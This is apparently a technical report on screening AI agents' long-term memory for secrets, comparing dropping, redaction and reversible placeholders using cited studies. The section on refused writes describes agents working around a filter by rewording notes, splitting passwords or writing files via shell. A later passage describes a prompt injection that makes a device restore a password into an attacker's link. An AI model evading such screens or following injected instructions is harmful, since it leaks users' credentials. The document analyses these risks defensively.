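An operator can measure recall by planting fake secrets. Spence tested a coding agent this way in *hardening redaction in my pi*, running six cases with dummy secrets. He then searched the session files and the recall index and found no leaks. With only six cases, the true leak rate could still be as high as 39%.

The operator should plant the fake values where real secrets appear, in chat messages, files and tool outputs, so that the agent composes the note itself. Afterwards, the operator searches every store for each value, including encoded and partial copies. The screen's log lists the writes it stopped. Recall is the fraction of writes containing a fake value that the screen stopped. Values the agent never tried to store don't count, because they never reached the screen.

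The fakes also need the right structure and checksum, or a scanner may correctly reject them. The words around them matter just as much. Mishra first put her fake keys in a variable called `SECRET`, and every rule seemed to work because the name itself triggered the scanner's generic rules. The faults appeared only after she chose a neutral name. A memory test should therefore include notes that label the password and notes that don't.

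If the operator expects a recall of about 90% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of test writes is:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

This takes about 550 planted fakes if the agent tries to store only a quarter of them. The formula also assumes that each write is an independent test. Mishra's results contradict that, since keys of a given type were either all caught or all missed, so the fakes should cover many types and wordings.

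Planted secrets can't measure precision, and they cover only the kinds of secrets the operator thought of, so someone also has to label real writes. Suppose the screen flags 2,000 of 100,000 writes, and 50 of 200 randomly chosen flagged writes contain a secret. Precision is then about 25%, give or take 6 points, and the screen caught about 500 writes that contain secrets.

The unflagged writes are harder to assess. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of the 98,000 and finds no secret, up to 0.3% of the 98,000 may still contain one, which would be 293 missed secrets. Recall could then be as low as 500/793, or 63%. To show that recall is at least 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 11,000 unflagged writes without finding a secret.

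Sampling suspicious writes more heavily makes better use of the reviewer's time. Suppose 3,000 of the unflagged writes mention a password or contain a long string of letters and digits. If the reviewer reads 300 of these and finds three secrets, the group contains an estimated 30. If the reviewer also reads 700 of the other 95,000 writes and finds none, the estimated recall is 500/530, or 94%. The larger group could still contain about 400 secrets, so the true recall could be much lower.

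*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this kind of weighting to test a classifier that looks for security rules in agents' instruction files. Reviewers labelled 60 pieces of text from each of three groups, and each labelled piece stood for about 2 to 63 others. The estimated recall was 67% (confidence interval 52% to 87%).

Labelling itself compromises privacy, because reviewers read real passwords and private details. If the screen refuses or changes flagged writes, the operator also has to keep the original text until the review is finished, in a separate store that the agent can't read.

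## Should flagged content be dropped, redacted or replaced?

How to treat flagged content depends mainly on whether the agent will need the value again. Passwords and keys usually don't belong in memory, because a later session can get them from wherever the organisation keeps them. For personal details that the user wants remembered, such as a home address, storing a placeholder and keeping the real value elsewhere is often better. Redaction makes sense when the detector raises many false alarms and the surrounding text is worth keeping. Experiments support parts of this advice, but nobody appears to have compared all the options on the same notes.

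### One note under four treatments

Suppose Marta's agent tries to save this note, and the screen flags the connection string and the clinic:

```
To run tests: export DB_URL=postgresql://billing:k7Vq2xLm9T@db.example.com:5432/invoices then make test. Due Thu noon, Marta at diabetes clinic after.
```

| Treatment | Text in memory | What a later session can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | None | Ask Marta for everything again |
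| Mask | `To run tests: export DB_URL=*** then make test. Due Thu noon, Marta at *** after.` | Use the command and the deadline, but only guess at what is missing |
| Typed placeholder | `To run tests: export DB_URL=<DATABASE_URL_1> then make test. Due Thu noon, Marta at <MEDICAL_1> after.` | Ask for the right kind of value, and avoid booking a meeting over a medical appointment |
| Typed placeholder with the value in a separate store | The same text as with a typed placeholder | Restore the connection string, if permitted, and run the tests immediately |

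A type label can reveal sensitive information. Anyone who reads `<MEDICAL_1>` learns that Marta has something medical on Thursday. `<APPOINTMENT_1>` would be safer and would still let the agent keep the afternoon free.

Numbered placeholders let an agent recognise that two notes concern the same person or account. This works across sessions only if the screen stores which value got which number. Otherwise `<EMAIL_1>` may stand for Marta's address in one note and a client's in another, and a merge could combine the two people into one record. Hindsight avoids this confusion by using markers that give only the type, such as `[REDACTED:github_token]`, but an agent in a later session then can't tell whether two notes contained the same token.

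### Masking and memory accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured how masking and placeholders affect the memory systems Mem0, Memobase and LangMem. Their detection model found the private items in the test conversations, and a program replaced them before the memory system received the text. GPT-4.1 then built the memories and answered 615 questions about the users, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Masked values stayed hidden in the answers. A program on the user's device restored the values behind typed placeholders, and apparently also those behind untyped placeholders such as `<Mask_1>`.

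| Treatment | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 65.37 | 68.62 | 38.62 |
| All private items masked with `***` | 38.70 | 26.75 | 21.63 |
| Untyped placeholders | 58.70 | 63.90 | 33.90 |
| Typed reversible placeholders | 64.07 | 67.89 | 37.89 |
| Typed reversible placeholders, PL4 items only | 65.28 | 68.29 | 38.54 |

Masking lowered accuracy by 17 to 42 points, but some of that loss was unavoidable because many of the test questions required values that masking had replaced with `***`, such as a user's blood type. An agent that mostly answers questions about preferences would lose less accuracy.

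Untyped placeholders accounted for 75% to 90% of the improvement over masking, depending on the system. Adding types gained another four to five points. The experiment didn't test typed placeholders without restoration, so it can't show how useful a label is when the original value can't be restored.

PersonaMem-v2's multiple-choice questions partly isolate the effect of placeholders, because each answer is a letter and restoring values in it can't change the score. Masking lowered scores on that test by 8 to 13 points, while typed placeholders lowered them by less than 2. For Mem0 and Memobase, most of the improvement over masking came from the types. Mem0 scored 44.05 with masking, 46.71 with untyped placeholders and 54.71 with typed ones. LangMem gained only about one point from types, so the value of types also depends on how the memory system uses the text.

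Protecting only PL4 items, the level for credentials and business secrets, lowered scores on the main test by less than 0.4 points. The scores are consistent with a scheme that gives half a point for a partly correct answer. If so, LangMem and Memobase each lost the equivalent of half a question out of 615, and Mem0 lost two questions. Differences this small may be chance. On PersonaMem-v2, Memobase lost the equivalent of five questions when Chen and colleagues protected PL4 items, although the conversations contained only 22 of them. These results don't show how permanently deleting credentials would affect scores, because the program restored them in the answers.

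How well placeholders work also depends heavily on the detector. When GPT-5.2 chose which text to replace, Mem0's accuracy with typed placeholders fell from 67.89 to 32.21, close to the score for masking. One reason may be inconsistency about where a value starts and ends. The program reuses a placeholder only when exactly the same value appears again, so if a detector marks "14 Mill Lane" in one message and "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" in the next, the same address gets two placeholders that seem unrelated.

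Chen and colleagues did not test dropping whole items. In their main test, 81% of the messages contained something private, so dropping those messages would have left little to remember. As *HEAMS* points out, a memory system that stores nothing keeps no prohibited information but also has no benefit.

### Realistic substitutes

A screen can also replace a value with a believable fake, such as another name or phone number. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that this preserved 94.85% of the meaning of messages sent to a language model, compared with 81.59% for placeholders. The score measures how similar two texts are, so substitutes that read like the original tend to score higher. *Say Something Else* (2026) tested seven models in multi-turn conversations and found that pseudonyms kept 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected text, while leaving information out kept 86.6%.

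Both results concern conversations, and long-term memory adds a risk. If the link between a fake phone number and the real one is lost, an agent in a later session can't tell that the number is fake and may call a stranger. If a placeholder such as `<PHONE_1>` loses its link, the agent can at least see that the real number is missing.

Placeholders can break too when a model rewrites the text around them. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, had two small models write summaries and reply letters from synthetic documents containing placeholders. A program then restored the original values. In English, it restored at least 99% of the placeholders in 760 answers. In Russian, it restored only 94.6% of the name placeholders, mainly because it produced wrong forms of surnames, which change with grammatical case. An earlier version also failed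 whenever a model dropped one of a placeholder's brackets.

An agent may rewrite a memory many times as it merges records. If each rewrite independently preserved 99% of placeholders, about 90% would survive ten rewrites. A memory system can avoid this loss by checking, after every merge, that each placeholder in the old records still appears in the new one.

### SP-Mem: restoring values with consent

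Wang and colleagues designed SP-Mem to keep a vaguer version of each private value in memory, so that the agent can often do without the exact one. The method depends on the type of value:

| Method | Original | Text in memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorten a name or use an alias | Maria Lombardi | `maria` |
| Keep the last four characters | 123456789012 | `bank_****9012` |
| Replace a number with a range | monthly income of 8500 | `upper_middle_income` |
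| Have a model write a general description | 1418 N Spruce Ave, Wichita, KS | `wichita_kansas` |

An agent that stores `wichita_kansas` in place of a street address can still recommend a restaurant in the right city. Keeping the last four characters is riskier. It leaves only 10,000 possible values for an eight-digit identity number, and it would suit passwords even less. If an attacker knew the last four characters of Marta's ten-character password, about 57 billion combinations of letters and digits would remain. A program making a billion guesses a second against a stolen password hash could try them all in under a minute.

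SP-Mem keeps the exact values in a protected store outside the searchable memory, and a mapping layer connects each vague version to its original. When the user asks for something, the system takes these steps:

1. A model works out what information the task requires.
2. If the task requires an exact private value, the system asks the user for consent.
3. The system retrieves the relevant records from the searchable memory.
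4. With consent, it restores only the private values that the task requires. Without consent, it keeps the vague versions.
5. A model writes the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this design with 5,400 queries from 100 synthetic users. On tasks that required only preferences, exact private values appeared in 0.33% of SP-Mem's answers, compared with 16.00% when the model received the user's full history. Part of that gap comes from giving the model less text, which any memory system does. When a task required private values but the user refused consent, exact values still appeared in 1.1% to 1.2% of answers. Some of these may be values that the detector missed, which would still be in the searchable memory.

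SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the tasks that needed a private value. When it fails to ask, the agent works with the vague version, which protects privacy but reduces usefulness. The benchmark fixed each user's consent in advance, whereas real users who get such requests every day may start agreeing without reading them.

GPT-4.1 judged how well SP-Mem's answers completed tasks that didn't involve a refusal. SP-Mem won or tied 77% to 96% of comparisons with Mem0, Zep and MemOS. Ties include cases in which GPT-4.1 changed its preference when the answers swapped places. Against the full history, SP-Mem won or tied 45% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model that produced the answers. The lowest figure was for Qwen3-14B, which gave a better answer with the full history in the other 55% of comparisons.

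Neither this study nor the MemPrivacy study tested dropping whole items. This study also left out credentials, which are the strongest case for dropping.

### What redaction leaves behind

Redaction removes only the text that the detector marks. An agent that has just configured a cloud service might save a note like this:

```
Deploy with AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIMW6ASF43DFX57X9 and AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=wJalr... (40 characters)
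```

With Hindsight's patterns, redaction would mask the key ID here but store the secret access key, while dropping the note would keep both out of memory. The redaction marker also makes the secret key easier to recognise, because a 40-character string next to `[REDACTED:aws_access_key]` is almost certainly the matching secret. Masking the ID offers little protection, since the ID may well appear in a log or another note.

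Such pairs are common in code. In files from GitHub's live search, Meli and colleagues found one half of a pair alongside the other at least 80% of the time, and nearly 90% of the time for Google's OAuth IDs, which identify an app that asks to use people's Google accounts. The rates were lower in the snapshot of licensed repositories, perhaps because those projects were more mature. They also found secrets for two or more services in 729 files.

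The share for AWS may be somewhat too high, because the pattern used for the secret access key accepts any 40 letters, digits and a few symbols, so it also matches the identifier of a code change. That makes the pattern useless for scanning all of an agent's notes but reasonable near a key ID, where a redactor could use it to remove the secret key as well. Nobody has measured how often agents write both the key ID and the secret key into one note. A note on how to deploy a program would be incomplete without both, so the rate could be as high as in code.

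Dropping a note works if the detector finds at least one sensitive value in it, while redaction works only if the detector finds all of them. If a note contains two secrets and the detector has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, dropping fails only when it misses both, which happens 4% of the time. Redaction leaves at least one secret behind 36% of the time.

The difference grows with the length of the text. Beskorovainyi's English documents contained about 26 sensitive values each. A tool with a 97% chance of finding each value would miss at least one in 55% of such documents. The best existing tool in that test left a complete value visible in 58%. Beskorovainyi's own program left one in only 0.2%, but the test documents came from the same generator used to develop it. An operator who chooses redaction for long session summaries should therefore count how many summaries have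 no sensitive values left, because the share of values found gives too favourable a picture.

### The cost of a false alarm

When the flagged text is harmless, redacting it usually loses much less than dropping the whole note. "Change 9f3c2ab… broke the tax calculation" becomes "Change *** broke the tax calculation", and the next session still has most of the lesson. In the earlier illustration with 100,000 writes, three quarters of the flagged notes were harmless, so dropping would lose three useful notes for every secret it stopped.

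Redaction also keeps the useful part of notes that do contain a secret. Marta's note includes a command, a deadline and the fact that she is away on Thursday afternoon, none of which would help an attacker log in.

A redacted note can occasionally be worse than no note. An agent that reads "Never run *** on the production server" can tell that something is dangerous but not what, and the model may guess wrong. The risk is lower if the redaction marker shows what type of value was removed and the agent is instructed never to guess a missing value.

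### Comparing expected costs

A rough calculation can show which treatment is cheapest. For a flagged item, let:

- p be the probability that it really contains a sensitive value
- q be the probability that redaction or replacement leaves a usable part of the value in memory
- a be the probability that the memory leaks, and b the probability that the separate store leaks
- H be the harm if the value leaks, in hours of work
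- V be the work lost if the screen drops the item, and v the work lost if it redacts the item

The numbers below are invented. The password is in a note on how to run some tests, and working out how to run them again would take an hour. The address is in a delivery note that the agent uses for ten orders. Retyping the address for each order would take the user half an hour in total, and the note's other instructions save another half hour.

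| | p | q | a | b | H | V | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 200 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Home address | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |

| Treatment | Expected cost | Password | Home address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store unchanged | p × a × H | 10 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Drop | V | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Redact | v + p × q × a × H | 2.1 hours | 0.68 hours |
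| Replace reversibly | p × (q × a + b) × H | 3 hours | 0.36 hours |

Dropping the password has the lowest expected loss of time, mainly because redaction leaves a usable part behind in one case in five. If that happened in fewer than 9% of cases, redaction would lose less time than dropping, so better detection can make redaction the better choice. Reversible replacement loses more time than redaction here because it creates another copy of the password. If the organisation's password store already holds the password, the placeholder can point to that entry, which avoids the extra expected hour.

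For the address, reversible replacement has the smallest total loss because the agent needs the value repeatedly. If the user needed only one delivery, redaction would lose about three minutes of work instead of half an hour, and its total loss would fall to 0.23 hours, below that of replacement.

The harm from a leaked address also varies widely between people. Hours of work are a poor measure of the harm to someone hiding from a violent former partner, but raising H to 2,000 gives an idea of the effect. The loss is then 18.5 hours for redaction, 36 hours for replacement and still one hour for dropping. A single rule for all addresses would therefore serve some users badly. A company that counts only its own losses would also store too much, since most of this harm falls on the user.

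### After a refused write

When a screen refuses a write that contains a password, the password stays in the agent's context window and the agent still has progress to save. It may reword the note, split the password over two lines or write to another file with a shell command. An agent can do this without bad intent if it treats the error as an ordinary obstacle to work around. Each new attempt is another chance for the screen to miss the password.

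A good error message makes it easy to choose the safe option. For Marta's note, it could state that the text contains a database password and suggest naming the environment variable instead. It should not repeat the password, since the message goes into the context window and probably the log. After one failed retry, the program can store a redacted version or give up on saving the note.

Refusing content silently can mislead an agent about what it has saved. Hindsight returns an error (code 422) when it blocks every item in a request, but its documentation mentions no such error when it blocks only some of them, so an agent could wrongly assume that it had saved everything. Hindsight can alert the operator and record the decision in an audit log, but neither the alert nor the log entry necessarily reaches the agent.

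*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) shows how an agent's own writes to memory can bypass a filter. It tested withdrawn memory records, not credentials. Without a filter, agents relying on these records took an unsafe action in 44.2% of 810 trials. Removing the records before retrieval reduced this to zero, as long as the agents wrote nothing back. When an agent had already made one bad decision and the system stored its conclusions as usual, the unsafe rate over the next three steps was 7.5%, 7.8% and 12.8%, despite the filter. The agent had created new records, which the filter left in place because they had not been withdrawn. A password can return to memory in the same way if the screen checks explicit notes but not end-of-session summaries.

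*PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a shared screen, prevents this more drastically. When its policy blocks a memory write, the program empties the model's context for that turn before the model runs, so the model has nothing to copy. The audit log records that content was excluded, but not the content itself. The published version covers only a single turn and has no lasting memory. The approach also wouldn't suit Marta, whose agent needs the connection string to run the tests.

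### Holding notes for human review

A screen can also quarantine a flagged note until a person reviews it. This is most useful when the detection is uncertain, as with a sentence that may contain a password. A key that matches a specific format hardly needs review.

Having people review every flagged note would take too long in most systems. The 1,984 flagged notes in the earlier illustration would take about 16.5 hours at 30 seconds each. People who approve harmless notes all day may also approve a real password out of habit. Reviews have to be prompt too, since a note about Thursday's deadline is useless on Friday. One solution is to store a redacted version immediately and restore the missing text if the reviewer approves it. If nobody responds within a set time, the system should delete the original.

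The user is usually the best reviewer for personal data. Marta already knows what her own note says, but a colleague reviewing it would learn about her appointment. She can't consent for other people in her notes, though. Little is known about how reliably memory systems ask users for approval. *HEAMS* lists asking before storing as a requirement when a user has set that rule, but none of its ten benchmarks tests it.

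The quarantine is an attractive target for attackers because it concentrates secrets. In the illustration, a quarter of quarantined notes contain a secret, which is 50 times the 0.5% rate among all writes. Reviewers can often judge a note from a masked version, in which case the system doesn't need to keep the secret.

### Risks of the separate store

Reversible replacement makes the memory safer but concentrates the risk in the separate store that holds the original values. That store contains only sensitive values, already sorted by type, so a thief wouldn't need a detector to find them. Encrypting the store helps if the key is kept on another system. The store should also release one value at a time, log every request and refuse requests for large numbers of values.

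MemPrivacy keeps its store on the user's device, so a break-in at the cloud provider exposes only placeholders. But the model in the cloud can't reason about a value it never receives. It can write "Your salary is `<INCOME_1>`" but can't calculate whether the user can afford a flat. For a task such as logging in to Marta's database, a program on her device would have to insert the password and run the command.

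Restoring placeholders can also leak a value. In the procedure Chen and colleagues publish, the device replaces every placeholder it recognises in a response without checking where the text will go. If a malicious web page got the agent to include a link ending in `<PASSWORD_1>`, the device would insert the real password, and opening the link would send it to the attacker. To prevent this, the device would also have to check the destination, for example by never restoring a password inside a web address.

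Losing the store turns every placeholder into a permanent redaction, so the operator needs backups, and each backup is another copy to protect. But the store makes deletion easier. If Marta wants the agent to forget her clinic, the operator can delete one entry, and the value can no longer be recovered from any note containing `<MEDICAL_1>`, including notes in old backups of the memory. The operator must also delete the entry from the store's own backups.

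*Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) encrypts some values into substitutes of the same format instead of storing the originals. A date, for instance, becomes another valid date, which can be decoded with the key alone. A single key is easier to protect than a database of originals. But anyone who obtains both the key and the memory can decode all these values, and the operator has no stored entry to delete to make one value unrecoverable.

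It is hard to justify keeping credentials in a new store. The default policy in Chen and colleagues' appendix prohibits keeping passwords and keys in databases, memory or logs and calls for "zero retention". Yet their procedure saves the original of every item it replaces, including passwords, in the local database. A developer who follows the policy would have to discard the originals of PL4 items instead.

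### Revoking secrets the screen has found

Keeping a password out of memory does not remove copies that may already exist in logs and tool outputs, and the screen may have missed an earlier copy. Only revoking the password protects against all of these copies.

Deletion is unreliable, as evidence from GitHub shows. In a 2019 study by Meli and colleagues, the developers who removed a leaked key left it in the project's history. Even rewriting that history would not have been enough, because the researchers could still recover deleted versions from GitHub using the versions' identifiers, which another GitHub service made easy to find. They concluded that little would help except deleting the whole repository or issuing new credentials. GitHub may have changed since then, but a secret in an agent's logs, summaries and backups is at least as hard to track down.

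The owner should first confirm that the flagged text is a real credential, because revoking the wrong one can stop a working system. For Marta's database password, the next steps would be:

1. Create a new password and give it to the invoicing program through the organisation's password store.
2. Check that the program works, then disable the old password.
3. Look through the database's access log for unfamiliar connections since she pasted the old password.
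4. Search the agent's logs and memory for remaining copies, which may reveal how the password got there.

If there are signs that someone is already using the password, the owner should disable it first and accept that invoicing will stop for a while.

Replacing credentials after every alert is tedious, and people may start ignoring the alerts. Credentials that expire within an hour reduce this work. Marta's agent could request a temporary database login for each session, and a copy in its notes would no longer work the next day.
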